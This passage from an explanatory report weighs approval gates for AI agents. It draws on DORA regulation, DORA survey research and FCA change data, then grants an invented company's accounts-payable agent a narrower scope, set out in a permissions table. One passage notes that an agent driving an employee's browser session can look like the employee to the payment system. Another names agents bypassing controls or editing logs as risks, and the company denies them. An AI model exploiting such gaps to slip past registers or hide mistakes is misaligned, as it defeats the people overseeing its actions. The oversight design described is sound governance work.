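The law gives some companies less freedom in how they decide. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their IT systems in a controlled way. It also makes the firm's management body ultimately responsible for IT risk. Detailed rules under the Act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. Firms must also have procedures for abandoning a change or recovering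 if it fails.

A financial firm therefore can't skip testing, even if its logs are excellent. Installing a payment agent or giving it a new tool would probably count as a change to an IT system, but paying an invoice would not. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for agents. The invented company isn't a financial firm, but it could still copy the separation between requesting and approving changes.

### Do approval gates reduce failures?

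DORA, the Act's usual abbreviation, is also the name of an unrelated research programme, now at Google, that studies how organisations deliver software. The programme's best-known finding about approvals is unfavourable to formal gates.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or closely with technology. It grouped them by how often their organisations released software, how long a release took, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of changes caused problems. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes, from a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

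Two of the four measures concern speed, and outside approval takes time, so part of this result is almost built in. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes, which is more informative. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, which suggests that confusion about the rules is itself a problem.

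The survey can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. It measured everything at one time, and a company with many failures may have set up a board because of them. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases.

DORA also recruited people through its contacts, mailing lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably overrepresents organisations that already use the practices DORA recommends. The report gives a 3% margin of error, but that calculation normally assumes a random sample, and this sample wasn't random.

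*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examines records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classified as major. Advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

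Those figures raise doubts about the boards but don't prove them useless. Major changes are more complex, so they might have failed even more often without a review. Teams may also fix obvious problems before a board sees them. In the same data, 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, although firms rushed some of the usual checks. But firms often make emergency changes in response to an incident that is already open, so they may not have recorded a second one.

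The FCA also found that firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. This is also weak evidence that governance helps, because the averages imply a sample of only about 30 firms, and stable firms may have fewer problems anyway.

Other sources suggest something similar. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, did not correlate with better availability or fewer failed changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* finds some results that favour human gates, but no strong evidence for them.

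The more recent *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases the amount of work that teams deliver but often makes the software less stable. This suggests that a company can't assume its old checks will keep up when AI increases the number of changes, though it doesn't show whether gates would help.

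The evidence is mostly against having a distant committee review every change. It bears much less on automated tests or on extra scrutiny for a few dangerous changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends both, along with review by colleagues who understand the work. It leaves committees to coordinate teams and settle major business trade-offs.

An admissibility test can follow that advice by having people examine the scenario once before launch and again after important changes, while software checks the 408 writes a day.

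### Paperwork, delay and unapproved agents

A gate can easily turn into paperwork. *Everything but the Software* (2026) describes one form of this, "process-gate inflation", in which a team adds procedures that make each change more work without showing a matching improvement in results. The case it examines doesn't show whether the extra work was worthwhile, because nobody measured how long the gates took or how many defects they prevented.

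For each scenario, the invented company should record the hours spent on the review, the faults the review found and the faults that appeared later. It can also submit a test scenario with a known flaw, such as a backup that doesn't restore, to see whether the examiners catch it. A low refusal rate alone is hard to interpret, because teams may have learned what the examiners look for and fixed those problems in advance. If the examiners miss the planted flaw, the company has a clearer reason to change the gate.

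It also helps if the form requires a test result rather than an assurance. Someone can write "Payments above €5,000 require approval" without testing it, but a record showing that the payment system held a €6,000 payment on every route is harder to produce without running the test.

Delaying a launch costs money. Suppose the accounts-payable agent would save three minutes per invoice, or 20 hours a day. A review that postpones the launch by ten working days loses 200 hours of staff time, and the examiners might spend another 100. At €50 an hour, the total is €15,000. A single wrong account number cost €45,000 in the earlier example, so the review would pay for itself if it had a one-in-three chance of preventing one such loss.

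An agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need the same review. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels based on factors such as their permissions and human oversight. IMDA reports that agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may need technical review and testing. Before it allows the most autonomous agents, MSD is also adding software that enforces its policies.

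Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days, which shows that a graded review needn't delay a project for long. It says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Both figures are the company's own, and a payment agent would probably need more testing.

The objection that strict gates drive people to unapproved agents is harder to answer. OpenAI argues that controls can push users towards less governed tools if they make legitimate work difficult. It gives no data, but the argument is plausible because an employee who has waited two months for an approved agent can often start using an unapproved one the same day.

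The company can refuse to issue credentials to agents that haven't passed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of trusted agents, denying access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. This works well for agents with their own accounts but less well for an agent that controls a browser. An employee can log in and let the agent use the employee's access, and the agent's clicks may then look like the employee's to the payment system.

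The company therefore needs controls that also apply to employees, such as the approval threshold in the payment system. It also needs an approved option that people are willing to use. After the first phase of its rollout, GovTech made its coding assistants easier to use while keeping technical limits in place. Users can now choose an isolated environment where the agent runs some commands without asking for approval each time, and GovTech no longer requires complex local software.

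A company can check whether its gate is driving people away by comparing the number of applications with the number of unregistered agents it finds. If applications fall while unregistered agents increase, a stricter gate may be making the company less safe.

### The verdict on the accounts-payable agent

The invented company approves the agent with a narrower scope. The agent may schedule payments to accounts that haven't changed, and it may draft edits to supplier records but not apply them.

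This leaves the agent with 400 of its 408 daily writes. An employee checks the other eight at five minutes each, which takes about 40 minutes a day, and spends another 20 minutes phoning suppliers who have changed their bank accounts. Approving the 20 payments above €5,000 takes another 40 minutes.

The drafts must stay in a queue that no other system reads. An employee saves a new account number only after the supplier has confirmed it by phone. Changes to phone numbers go through the queue too, because the confirmation call depends on them.

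The narrower scope removes the agent's most dangerous combination of permissions, which was changing a bank account and then paying it. The agent can still pay the wrong amount to a genuine supplier. If a regular supplier has agreed to deduct overpayments from its next invoice, that deduction is a workable compensating action. One-off suppliers may never send another invoice, so rollback fails for them, and the company relies instead on a limit. The finance director accepts a possible loss of €10,000 on payments to these suppliers. Each payment counts towards the limit until the supplier confirms that the amount was right. Once unconfirmed payments reach €10,000, a person has to approve any more.

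If tests show that the payment system releases a €6,000 payment without approval, or that staff can't cancel a batch of wrong payments before 16:00, the company rejects the scenario until it has fixed the problem. The verdict expires after six months, or sooner if a change requires retesting.

Even this version lets the agent schedule up to €900,000 of payments a day without individual approval, which is more than a strict reading of the six agencies' advice allows. The head of accounts payable should record why the company accepts this and which controls make it reasonable. A company that can't enforce those controls should limit the agent to drafting payments, as with supplier edits, and have employees schedule the payments.

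| Action | Verdict | Reason | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and supplier records | Admit for current work only | The agent needs them, but nobody can reliably take back a disclosure | Access only to open invoices and the suppliers concerned; no web access or outgoing email |
| Schedule payments of up to €5,000 to regular suppliers' unchanged accounts | Admit | Staff can cancel before the run, and suppliers deduct overpayments later | One payment per invoice, a weekly total for each supplier, and a 15:00 cut-off |
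| Schedule payments above €5,000 to unchanged accounts | Admit with a person's approval | One mistake could cost much more | The payment system holds the money until someone approves |
| Schedule payments of up to €5,000 to one-off suppliers' unchanged accounts | Admit up to a total of €10,000 awaiting confirmation | The company may not recover an overpayment, so it limits the loss | The payment system requires approval beyond the limit |
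| Schedule payments to new or recently changed accounts | Refuse; an employee schedules them | The money could go to a fraudster | The payment system rejects these requests from the agent's account |
| Edit supplier records, including phone numbers | Admit for drafting only | One wrong account number misdirects every later payment | The agent's account can't save edits; an employee checks and saves them |
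| Make manual payments, change payment limits or edit logs | Refuse | Any of these could bypass the other controls or hide a mistake | The agent's account has none of these permissions |
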